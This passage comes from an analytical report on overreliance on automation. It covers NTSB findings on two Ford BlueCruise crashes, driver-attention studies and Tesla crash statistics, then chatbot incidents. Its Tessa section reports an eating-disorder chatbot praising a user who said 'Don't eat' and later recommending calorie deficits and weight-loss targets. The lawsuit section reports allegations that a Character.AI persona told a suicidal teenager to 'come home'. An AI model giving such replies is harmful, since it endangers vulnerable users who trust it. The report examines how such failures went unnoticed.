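In both cases the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. It attributed the San Antonio driver's failure to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, that stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, as contributing factors. It attributed the Philadelphia driver's failure to alcohol impairment, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and to likely phone use that stemmed from overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. There it listed the driver's speeding and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise properly to its speed controls as contributing factors.

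The evidence that the driver relied too much on BlueCruise is stronger in the San Antonio crash. That driver had owned the car since it was new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and understood what BlueCruise could do. The NTSB never learned how well the Philadelphia driver knew the system, and people who drink and drive also use their phones in cars without it.

The NTSB did not mention the camera system in either probable cause, though it found the system ineffective and had listed Tesla's weak monitoring as a contributing factor in the Mountain View crash. It doesn't explain the difference. It may have left the system out because it is hard to show that better warnings would have saved anyone, since one driver had already received two warnings and the other was drunk.

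The NTSB recommended that Ford redesign the monitoring in its new vehicles to add up short distractions, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and warn drivers sooner. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on and to limit speeding. These recommendations do not cover the cars Ford has already sold. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require comparable monitoring in all new Level 2 cars and wrote to the Transportation Secretary about its findings of weak federal oversight. The NTSB's news release (2026) led with the drivers' overreliance, but Jennifer Homendy, the agency's chair, directed her comments at manufacturers and regulators: "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology."

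Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would give the recommendations "serious consideration", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. The first statement is largely fair, since the NTSB found no mechanical fault in either car. However, one recording module in the San Antonio car failed to save any data about the crash. Ford's statement also does not address the main criticism, that the monitoring system worked as Ford designed it and still rated both drivers attentive.

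NHTSA's defects office opened an investigation into the two crashes, WardsAuto reports, and later escalated it, according to Carscoops. In July 2025, NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest in helping to write monitoring standards, but that NHTSA had the expertise to write them alone. NHTSA presented early research results that November. The Philadelphia driver is charged with homicide while driving under the influence. The case was pending at the end of March 2026, with no trial date, according to Newsday.

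### How Ford found out, and what the federal database can show

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw a post by the driver on an owners' forum. NTSB investigators told Ford about the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened. They had heard about it from a state police officer.

Both cars could send data to Ford wirelessly. In Philadelphia, the car's emergency-call system reported a frontal crash with deployed airbags, but not whether BlueCruise was on. A separate data programme, which did not record the crash, showed that hands-free mode was on 23 seconds before it. Ford had built these programmes for other purposes, and they did not automatically combine the two facts. In San Antonio, the emergency-call system made no call. Ford ships cars with it switched off, and the owner has to turn it on and pair a phone.

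Regulators depend on manufacturers to report crashes, and manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. Since 2021, NHTSA has required them to report any crash in which a Level 2 system was on within the 30 seconds before impact, if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle was towed away, or the crash involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.

By the end of 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. Nine manufacturers had reported fewer than ten each. These counts don't reliably show which systems are more dangerous, because Tesla's cars report crashes to the company automatically. Such reports led to 83% of Tesla's filings and are rare from other manufacturers. Excluding them for all manufacturers would cut Tesla's share to roughly 56%, by a calculation from the NTSB's percentages. This correction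 is rough, because Tesla would have heard of some of those crashes in other ways.

Suppose two companies' systems are each involved in 100 serious crashes over the same distance. If one company hears of 90 and the other of 10, the first looks nine times as dangerous in the database, though the two are equally safe. The database also lacks the miles people drive with each system on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report those miles. The NTSB concluded from the Ford cases that the database probably misses many crashes. Nobody can therefore use the figures to rank manufacturers by safety or to clear Tesla.

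Even when a crash reaches the database, the car may not have recorded what investigators need. US rules on crash recorders don't cover Level 2 systems. Neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on in these crashes without Ford's help and a special tool from a supplier. In Philadelphia, the main BlueCruise module kept only two seconds of data from before impact, so investigators could not tell when the car ahead had swerved.

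In 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording time from 5 seconds to 20, but it did not add data on automation, and in 2025 it dropped a plan to consider doing so. Since July 2022 the European Union has required new models to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The NTSB has now asked NHTSA to require records of when a Level 2 system was on and what warnings it gave. It also asked NHTSA to make manufacturers fit new Level 2 cars with equipment that notifies the manufacturer of reportable crashes.

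## Studies of drivers using partial automation on real roads

The two Ford drivers came to investigators' attention because they crashed, so their habits may not be typical. To learn how people ordinarily use Level 2 systems, researchers run naturalistic studies, in which volunteers make their normal trips in cars fitted with cameras. These studies are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but they show where drivers look and what they do with their hands when no experimenter is in the car.

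### Where drivers look

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten people who commuted on a busy interstate in a Tesla Model S for a week and used Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable. The drivers looked at the road ahead 74% of the time. With Autopilot on, their single glances were longer, and so was the longest total time they spent looking away in a cluster of glances. Gaspar and Carney stress these unusually long "outlier" glances. An average can hide them, but one long look away at the wrong moment can cause a crash.

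Morando and colleagues modelled drivers' glances around the time they switched Autopilot off, using 290 cases from ordinary motorway driving (*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, 2021). Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than with it off. Drivers did not compensate with longer looks ahead, according to a passage ScienceAlert quotes from the paper.

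Comparing the same people before and after they switch Autopilot off removes differences between careful and careless drivers. But drivers choose when to switch it off, and some probably do so because the road ahead needs more attention, and would have looked at it more anyway. In a second paper, *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), Morando and colleagues studied 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing motorway traffic. Immediately after switching Autopilot on, the owners looked down and at the centre screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Difficult traffic cannot easily explain these changes. However, some owners may have switched Autopilot on because they already wanted to look at something else, in which case Autopilot gave them the opportunity to do so but did not make them less attentive.

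The pattern also appears in cars other than Teslas. *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement while using driving automation systems* used data from 19 drivers in Virginia. It reports that they spent more time looking away and browsed their phones more when driver assistance was active than when it was available but off.

### A month with a Volvo

For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds steering but requires hands on the wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. By then, they were also more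 than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Cruise control alone produced no such increase, which suggests that automating the steering caused it.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 29 drivers around Boston in *Rinse and repeat*. A journal published a version in 2025 as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. The first of the three groups came from the 2021 trial, so this study and the paper on that trial are not independent evidence, although the NTSB cites both. Analysts reviewed the video of motorway driving second by second and noted when drivers handled a phone, used the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or did similar tasks.

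| Group | Time distracted, weeks 1–2: manual | Weeks 1–2: Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4: manual | Weeks 3–4: Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist on, first and second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

At first, Groups A and B were cautious and were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. In the second half of the month, they were more distracted with it, as expected from the laboratory work on learned trust. Group C was distracted for about a third of its Pilot Assist time from the start.

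Group B's 24.7% calls for caution because it comes from only 36 minutes of driving by ten people (last column). That is about nine minutes of distraction, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar tasks, so one driver eating a meal could account for much of it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. That fits the second half of the month, but over the whole month, group A's figures weighted by hours come to about 11% with Pilot Assist and 14% without. In the second half, the difference in overall distraction was statistically significant only for group B. The increase in hands-free driving was significant for groups A and C, but hands-free driving still took up only 6.2% and 2.0% of their Pilot Assist time in that half.

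It is also unclear why group C behaved differently. Volvo dealers had updated the software so that the steering worked more continuously and the warnings were more prominent. The researchers had also begun recruiting people by their weekly motorway mileage, and their training for group C emphasised the system's benefits. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said his team could not be sure that the software explained the differences. But the NTSB cites the study as showing that later systems with more continuous steering led to more distraction, which is a firmer conclusion than the study's design allows.

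Results from drivers on set routes do not entirely agree. McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024), in *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0*, tested 30 people on two interstates before and after six weeks of daily practice with Level 2 cars. Reagan and colleagues summarise this research as finding that, after practice, drivers had a higher workload with automation than without it. The results may be compatible, since monitoring a car properly is tiring, and people may do it on a test drive but can skip it on their own commute.

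### Learning when the car will complain

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how drivers adapt to reminders meant to keep them attentive. They lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Autopilot in these cars still relied only on the torque check.

The first reminder was silent, with a grey icon of hands on a wheel, a written instruction and a flashing blue light on the centre screen. If the driver did not respond, usually within 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car began to beep. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the trip. The driver could end the sequence at any point before the lockout by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it.

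| Week | First reminders only, per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | Escalated warnings, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts (number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 warnings, one every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at motorway speed. Over the month, as they learned that only late responses had consequences, they triggered more first reminders but let fewer escalate.

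Mueller and colleagues compared drivers' behaviour around the reminders in the first and fourth weeks. They measured it during each first reminder and for up to ten seconds before and after. By the fourth week, the share of that time with no hands on the wheel had risen by 33 percentage points. The share spent looking away from both the road and the screen had risen by 9 points, as had the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a warning ended. David Harkey, IIHS's president, said drivers had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

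Reminders to hold the wheel also distracted drivers from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first reminder but only 56% of the time during it, because many looked at the screen where the message appeared. In about half of the cases that analysts could judge, the reminder appeared even though the driver already had a hand on the wheel.

The study has limits beyond its size. The researchers analysed behaviour only around warnings, so the study does not show how attentive people were for the rest of each trip. The volunteers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car. Shorter lapses are probably safer than longer ones if the number of lapses stays the same, but IIHS says lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little value.

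### Crash rates with and without partial automation

Partial automation might prevent enough crashes to offset any caused by driver distraction. To test this, researchers have to separate its effect from that of automatic emergency braking, which works whether or not the driver has switched on partial automation. Carmakers often fit both to the same car, so simply comparing these cars with older ones would count crashes prevented by emergency braking as a benefit of partial automation.

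The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, compared insurance claims for cars with different combinations of features. eDriving, a driver-safety company, reports the results for BMWs and Minis from model years 2013 to 2017. Cars with collision warnings and emergency braking had 7% fewer claims for damage to the insured car and 13% fewer for damage to other people's property. Cars that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer property-damage claims. BMW's Level 2 system brought no further statistically significant reduction, and neither did Nissan's.

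Insurance records do not show what kind of road a crash happened on, so minor collisions in town could mask a benefit on motorways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for one in police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, using the same BMWs and Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019. According to AutoInformed, she restricted the analysis to rear-end and lane-departure crashes, which partial automation could plausibly prevent, and examined those on motorways. She tested whether cars with a Level 2 system crashed less than would be expected from emergency braking and lane-departure prevention alone, using negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce. IIHS (2024) reports that partial automation gave these cars no additional safety benefit.

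These findings do not show that the systems caused crashes. Cicchino could not tell whether the system was on, so the analysis could have missed a real benefit. If drivers used the system for 10% of their miles and it prevented 20% of the crashes in those miles, total crashes would fall by only 2%. The cars are also old, and newer systems may do better. The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger, since Reagan and colleagues cite several studies that found fewer crashes in cars with crash-avoidance features.

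### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla counters with its own figures, in which cars on Autopilot travel several times as far between crashes as the average American car. The comparison is unreliable because the two figures cover different types of crashes, roads and cars.

Tesla's crash count for Autopilot consists mostly of airbag crashes, which by NHTSA's figure are only 18% of the crashes police record. Comparing it with all police-recorded crashes for the average car therefore makes Autopilot look safer than a like-for-like comparison would. Suppose, for illustration, that cars on Autopilot have one crash in Tesla's count every 5 million miles and the average car has one police-recorded crash every 500,000. Counting only airbag crashes would give the average car one every 2.8 million miles (500,000 ÷ 0.18), reducing Autopilot's apparent advantage from ten times to about 1.8 times.

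Drivers use Autopilot largely on motorways, which have the lowest rate of fatal crashes of any road type. If airbag crashes were half as common per mile on motorways as on roads in general, the comparison figure would double to 5.6 million miles. Teslas are also newer than the average car and have emergency braking. If similar cars without partial automation crashed 20% less often than average, the figure would rise further to 6.9 million.

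| Comparison group | Miles per crash | Apparent safety of Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average car, all police-recorded crashes | 0.5 million | 10 times as safe |
| Counting only crashes with airbags | 2.8 million | 1.8 times as safe |
| Counting only motorways (assumed half the rate) | 5.6 million | 0.9 times as safe |
| Counting only similar cars (assumed 20% fewer crashes) | 6.9 million | 0.7 times as safe |

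The 18% is the only measured figure in this example, and it may not hold on motorways, where crashes happen at higher speeds and airbags probably deploy more often. Autopilot would still appear safer under milder assumptions, but plausible corrections can be large enough to reverse the result, so the published ratio does not establish whether Autopilot is safer.

Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven manually largely controls for vehicle age and partly controls for differences in how crashes are defined. It does not control for road type, because manual driving includes more city streets and junctions. A fair test would need to compare crashes per mile for similar cars on the same roads, with the system on and off.

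### Remedies tested on drivers

Escalating alerts change behaviour. In Mueller and colleagues' Tesla trial, drivers responded faster after the first week and let fewer warnings escalate. However, the trial had no comparison group without alerts, and the improvement was in compliance with the torque check. The same alerts tied to a camera might teach drivers to look at the road, or to look up just often enough to avoid a warning, as Ford's five-second count allowed.

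The evidence for lockouts is weaker. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but 12 of the 16 involved one driver. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds at least once. They may not have understood the message. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver's hands were already on the wheel when the warnings began, so lockouts based on steering torque may sometimes penalise drivers who are holding the wheel. Even if drivers learn nothing from a lockout, it stops those who ignore repeated warnings from using the system for the rest of the trip.

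Shared steering is meant to keep drivers involved so that they need fewer warnings. The NTSB describes research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems that yield to a light touch on the wheel instead of resisting it. These systems keep the car less precisely centred in its lane, and drivers can feel this, which discourages them from leaving all the steering to the car. The NTSB reports that shared steering improves engagement, but the benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise allowed drivers to make small steering corrections without switching it off, but neither Ford driver was using this feature as intended before the crashes.

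The Volvo trial also shows that keeping drivers' hands on the wheel does not guarantee that they watch the road. Volvo told the researchers that its updates let drivers steer more before lane centring cut out. In the second half of the month, group C's hands-free spells with Pilot Assist averaged about 4 seconds, compared with 11 for group A, which drove before the updates. That is consistent with the updates working as intended, though the groups differed in other ways. Group C was nevertheless the most distracted group.

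Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to intervene. The NTSB cites work by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who noticed a hazard but expected the car to deal with it. A camera that tracks gaze would classify these drivers as attentive. Expectations also vary by make of car. In a survey of owners of three makes, the share comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%.

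When IIHS first rated the safeguards in partial driving automation systems, it rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and only one, from Lexus, acceptable (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). In March 2026, the NTSB said that designs that keep drivers engaged are a stronger approach than instructions and warnings, and asked the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that promote such designs.

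## Tessa, 2023: an eating-disorder chatbot that gave dieting advice

Unlike drivers, chatbot users have little besides the reply itself to judge it by, so someone else has to catch bad advice. Several organisations were well placed to do this for Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), but it was switched off only after an outsider shared screenshots.

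### A scripted course and its trial

Tessa delivered Body Positive, a course meant to prevent eating disorders rather than treat them. NEDA funded the research team in 2018. The team, which the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped to lead, adapted an older online programme in which human moderators encouraged participants. The moderators improved results but cost too much to use with large numbers of people, so the team replaced them with a chatbot. X2AI, now called Cass, supplied the software.

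*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot course for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. The course had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as critical comments, exercise and images of thinness in the media. The team wrote the replies in advance, and the software chose among them, partly by classing each user's message as positive, negative or unsure.

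*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports the randomised trial, in which researchers assigned 700 high-risk women to either the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months.

| Outcome, chatbot compared with waiting list | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns about weight and shape | Larger reduction (*d* = −0.20) | Larger reduction (*d* = −0.19) |
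| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | Larger reduction (*d* = −0.29) | No significant difference |
| Acceptance of thinness as an ideal | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Odds of remaining free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

*d* is the gap between two groups, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.20 means that the average woman in the chatbot group improved more than about 58% of the women on the waiting list. This effect is small but worthwhile for a free program.

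The last row would matter most to a charity, but it is easy to misread. If 80% of the waiting-list group had stayed well (an invented figure), odds 2.13 times as high would mean that about 89% of the chatbot group did, not twice as many. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.26 to 3.59. Because the trial compared Tessa with a waiting list, it can't show how Tessa compares with a person on a helpline.

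Tessa's scripted replies also caused trouble. When asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and the chatbot congratulated her. The team found such errors by reading transcripts every month, and replaced much of the automatic praise with neutral wording. The new reply thanked the user for thinking about the question but still did not challenge her answer.

The team also learned that changing one part of the software could break another. In January 2020 they added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID, and afterwards some people could not stop the chatbot from messaging them. Chan and colleagues recommended that teams track every change and that reviewers keep reading transcripts even after a program is "finalized".

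### The plan to close the helpline

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. It also ran a helpline, which nearly 70,000 people used in the last full year. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, contacts had more than doubled since the pandemic began, and many callers were suicidal or suffering abuse. The helpline depended on volunteers without crisis training. It could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply. NEDA's managers also worried about legal liability and insurance costs.

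Meanwhile the paid staff had voted four to none to unionise, in a count dated 17 March 2023, according to the US labour relations board's docket, *National Eating Disorders Association* (NLRB, 2023). On 31 March, four days after the staff notified NEDA that the vote had been certified, NEDA's board chair told them that the helpline would wind down, "with a transition to Tessa" expected around 1 June. The union called this retaliation. NEDA denied any connection and said it had been considering closure for three years.

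NEDA later said that Tessa was never a replacement for the helpline and that people had confused two separate decisions. Its own announcements had encouraged the confusion. NEDA told volunteers in an email on 31 March that it would "pivot" to Tessa, which it described as "moderated, fully automated". A volunteer could reasonably have taken "moderated" to mean that a person was watching, but the researchers used it to mean that the chatbot itself was the moderator. Fitzsimmons-Craft said that Tessa was not a "listening ear" like the helpline.

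### Cass's upgrade and the dieting advice

By then Tessa differed from the program the researchers had tested. During 2022 Cass added what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature" to its chatbots, including Tessa, which used generative AI to compose new replies. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) dates the change to some time after the February launch, so the feature had probably been in place for about five months or more when its answers caused a public scandal.

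NPR broadcast its story about the helpline on 24 May 2023, and the publicity led Sharon Maxwell to try the chatbot. Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, asked how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the reply included resources for "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, Tessa recommended a daily calorie deficit and a weekly weight-loss target. Screenshots that The Wall Street Journal reviewed show that, during the 35-minute exchange, it also suggested tracking calories and weighing herself daily.

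Maxwell posted about it on Instagram on 29 May. Global News' *Eating disorder AI chatbot disabled after giving out weight-loss advice* reports that Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried the chatbot and got similar advice. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

NEDA first blamed outsiders. It told Cheddar News that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming" and that somebody had hacked the chatbot. Thorbecke's *National Eating Disorders Association takes its AI chatbot offline* reports that NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, blamed "bad actors" trying to trick the chatbot. People were testing Tessa that weekend, and Cass said many of them had asked repeatedly about losing weight. But any visitor might have asked Maxwell's opening question, and the generative feature that the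 vendor had added could explain the generated answers without a hack.

In June, Rauws said that the contract covered the change, while Thompson said that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both statements could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody at Cass thought this one needed separate discussion with NEDA. Even then, a contract that permitted the change would not have helped NEDA supervise it. NEDA was not paying for the service, which may have left it with little say over upgrades.

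### Who could have noticed

| Who | What they could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| NEDA | The live chatbot, complaints and the contract | Passed complaints to Cass; says it thought the original scripted system was still running |
| Cass | The new feature and the records of conversations | Corrected individual answers after complaints |
| The researchers | The original scripts and the trial results | Continued to describe Tessa as scripted |
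| Users | The replies to their own questions | Specialists recognised the bad advice and reported it |

Cass knew the most about the software and had safeguards in place, but they suited Tessa's users poorly. Rauws said that the feature drew only on authoritative sources, that its answers carried disclaimers and that Cass could fix a reported flaw in under an hour. But advice from authoritative sources can still be wrong for a particular user. Doctors told The Wall Street Journal that Tessa's weight-loss target could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but not for someone with a disorder such as anorexia. The disclaimer advised users to consult a healthcare provider, which left them to check the advice themselves, much as an owner's manual does with drivers. Cass also could not fix a flaw until someone recognised it.

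The researchers could have recognised it, but they were describing a version that no longer existed. In NPR's story of 24 May, Fitzsimmons-Craft said that Tessa "can't go off the rails". After the shutdown, she told WIRED that she did not know how the dieting advice had got into Tessa (*An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice*, 2023). WMAR reports that she later reviewed Maxwell's exchange and concluded that the chatbot had been improvising with AI.

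NEDA had at least one earlier warning. In October 2022, Tessa advised Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder organisation, to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws says this text was scripted, not generated, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it. If NEDA had asked Fitzsimmons-Craft at the time, it would have learned that users were receiving text from outside the tested programme, though it might not have discovered the generative feature. Rauws describes a second incident, early in 2023, in which NEDA reported a generated answer. Thompson says she does not know which incident he means.

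Ostroff, Maxwell and Conason all knew the field well. An ordinary visitor at risk of an eating disorder would have found conventional dieting advice on the website of a charity she had reason to trust, with no sign that it came from outside the course. Thompson said that only a small share of Tessa's roughly 2,500 users had received harmful advice, but nobody has published a count that would confirm this. The public complaints came from people testing the chatbot, so they do not show what happened to users who took its advice seriously.

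### Why the trial did not cover the new version

The trial tested a fixed set of replies, all of which an expert could have read beforehand. Nobody can review every reply in advance when a chatbot generates them. The generative feature also let Tessa answer questions that the course had never covered, and the trial offers no evidence about those answers. Other teams have since run trials of therapy chatbots that generate their replies, but they tested different products.

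The eight scripted conversations may still have worked as well as before. NEDA could fairly have cited the trial as evidence for them, but not for the whole chatbot, because users saw both kinds of reply in the same window. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that Thompson mentioned the 700-woman trial when discussing the suspension.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it already contained a proprietary AI algorithm. Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid. The algorithm sorted users' messages, sometimes wrongly, but the replies still came from the script. The article's example is a user who listed everything she hated about herself and was told to keep recognising her great qualities. That reply was a standard scripted line, and the researchers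 used the algorithm to help fix it.

### What a check on changes would have required

NEDA needed to know about the upgrade before it went live and to have the power to refuse it. A contract could have required Cass to give notice of any change to what Tessa could say, including changes across its whole platform. For NEDA to refuse a platform-wide change, Cass would have needed a way to switch it off for one client.

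Someone with clinical knowledge also had to test the new version. The dieting advice could have passed a general accuracy test, so the standard for these users had to rule out weight-loss targets and calorie counting, however the question was phrased. Testers would have had to repeat their questions, since a generative system can give different answers to the same question. Maxwell got the advice within 35 minutes and Conason reproduced it, which suggests that even an afternoon of testing would have found the fault.

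A new six-month trial for every edit would be excessive. Correcting a scripted line requires someone to read the new line in context. Letting software compose its own lines makes the chatbot different from the one tested in the trial, and would justify at least a supervised pilot before the charity offered it to people at risk.

Reading conversations after launch could also have caught the problem. If one conversation in 100 contained dieting advice, a reviewer who read 100 at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one example (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one who read 300 would have a 95% chance. NEDA might even have been able to have every conversation read. During development, the researchers reviewed comments from 2,409 users, almost as many people as used Tessa on NEDA's site, in at most 60 hours. Over the 15 months that Tessa was available, that is about an hour a week, which by itself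 is a poor reason not to review conversations. Generated answers probably take longer to judge than scripted ones, however, and users would have to know that staff might read their messages.

In EU legal terms, Cass was roughly the provider, which builds a system, and NEDA the deployer, which uses it. Although NEDA could not have inspected Cass's code, it could have tested Tessa by asking it how to lose weight.

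### What followed

Both organisations apologised. Thompson said that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content. NEDA did not bring back the helpline, and Thompson pointed people to NEDA's website, a screening tool and the Crisis Text Line, a separate charity.

The labour dispute ended without a public finding on the union's claim. NLRB's *NEDA* (2023) lists a charge against the association from 3 April, and a second NLRB docket lists another from 8 May. The board approved the withdrawal of both on 31 May, the day after Tessa went offline, which does not establish whether the closure was lawful. In a statement published two days later in Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do* (2023), the dismissed workers still accused NEDA of knowingly breaking labour law.

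Researchers have continued to work on scripted chatbots for eating disorders. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a rule-based chatbot that delivers a single session to people waiting for treatment. Fitzsimmons-Craft worried that the scandal would distract from people who cannot get other care, telling WIRED, "We're losing sight of the people this can help."

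## Character.AI and ChatGPT: lawsuits over users' deaths

Specialists exposed Tessa's bad advice by testing the chatbot and complaining. Adam Raine's parents say they learned what ChatGPT had told their 16-year-old son only when they searched his devices after he died. They and other families argue that the company should have noticed first. Much of what the public knows about these conversations comes from legal complaints, in which the plaintiffs choose the extracts.

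### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. He had been talking on Character.AI to a persona modelled on Daenerys Targaryen, a character in *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in a Florida federal court that October. The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs the service; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which had employed both men before they started the company and later rehired them.

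Garcia alleged that the company presented its chatbot as a friend, a romantic partner and even a psychotherapist. According to Legal Reader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), her lawyers stressed that Character.AI had few, if any, ways to protect her son or tell an adult how often he used the chatbot and what he discussed with it. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, summarises further allegations that the chatbot told Setzer to "come home" after he expressed suicidal thoughts and that it did not direct him to a helpline. Google replied that it had no role in his death, and Character Technologies said it cared deeply about users' safety.

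Garcia's claims included negligence, deceptive trade practices and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Character Technologies answered that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the case. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes the company's argument that the suit would "impose liability for expressive content" and violate the rights of millions of users. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the defendants compared the personas to computer-controlled characters in video games.

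On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google. Courthouse News reports that she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". In her view, they had to show that a chatbot resembled a protected medium in the respects that earn protection.

Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to call chatbot output speech "at this stage", which is not a ruling that it lacks protection, although some headlines suggested it was. According to the Free Speech Center, she also allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, which preserved part of the free-speech defence. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes this combination as odd and suggests the judge was uncomfortable with the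 subject. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argued in a brief that she had broken with a long tradition of extending the First Amendment to new forms of communication. This objection has some force, since users plainly read the replies as language. But the comparison with video games is weaker than it looks, because a writer chose the lines in a scripted game, while nobody at Character Technologies chose the reply Setzer received.

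The case never reached a jury. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases. Those cases came from Colorado, New York and Texas, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026). The filings did not disclose the terms, which still needed judges' approval. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. Conway had ruled on whether Garcia could sue, but no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

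### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, was telling it about his anxiety by late autumn, and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March 2025.

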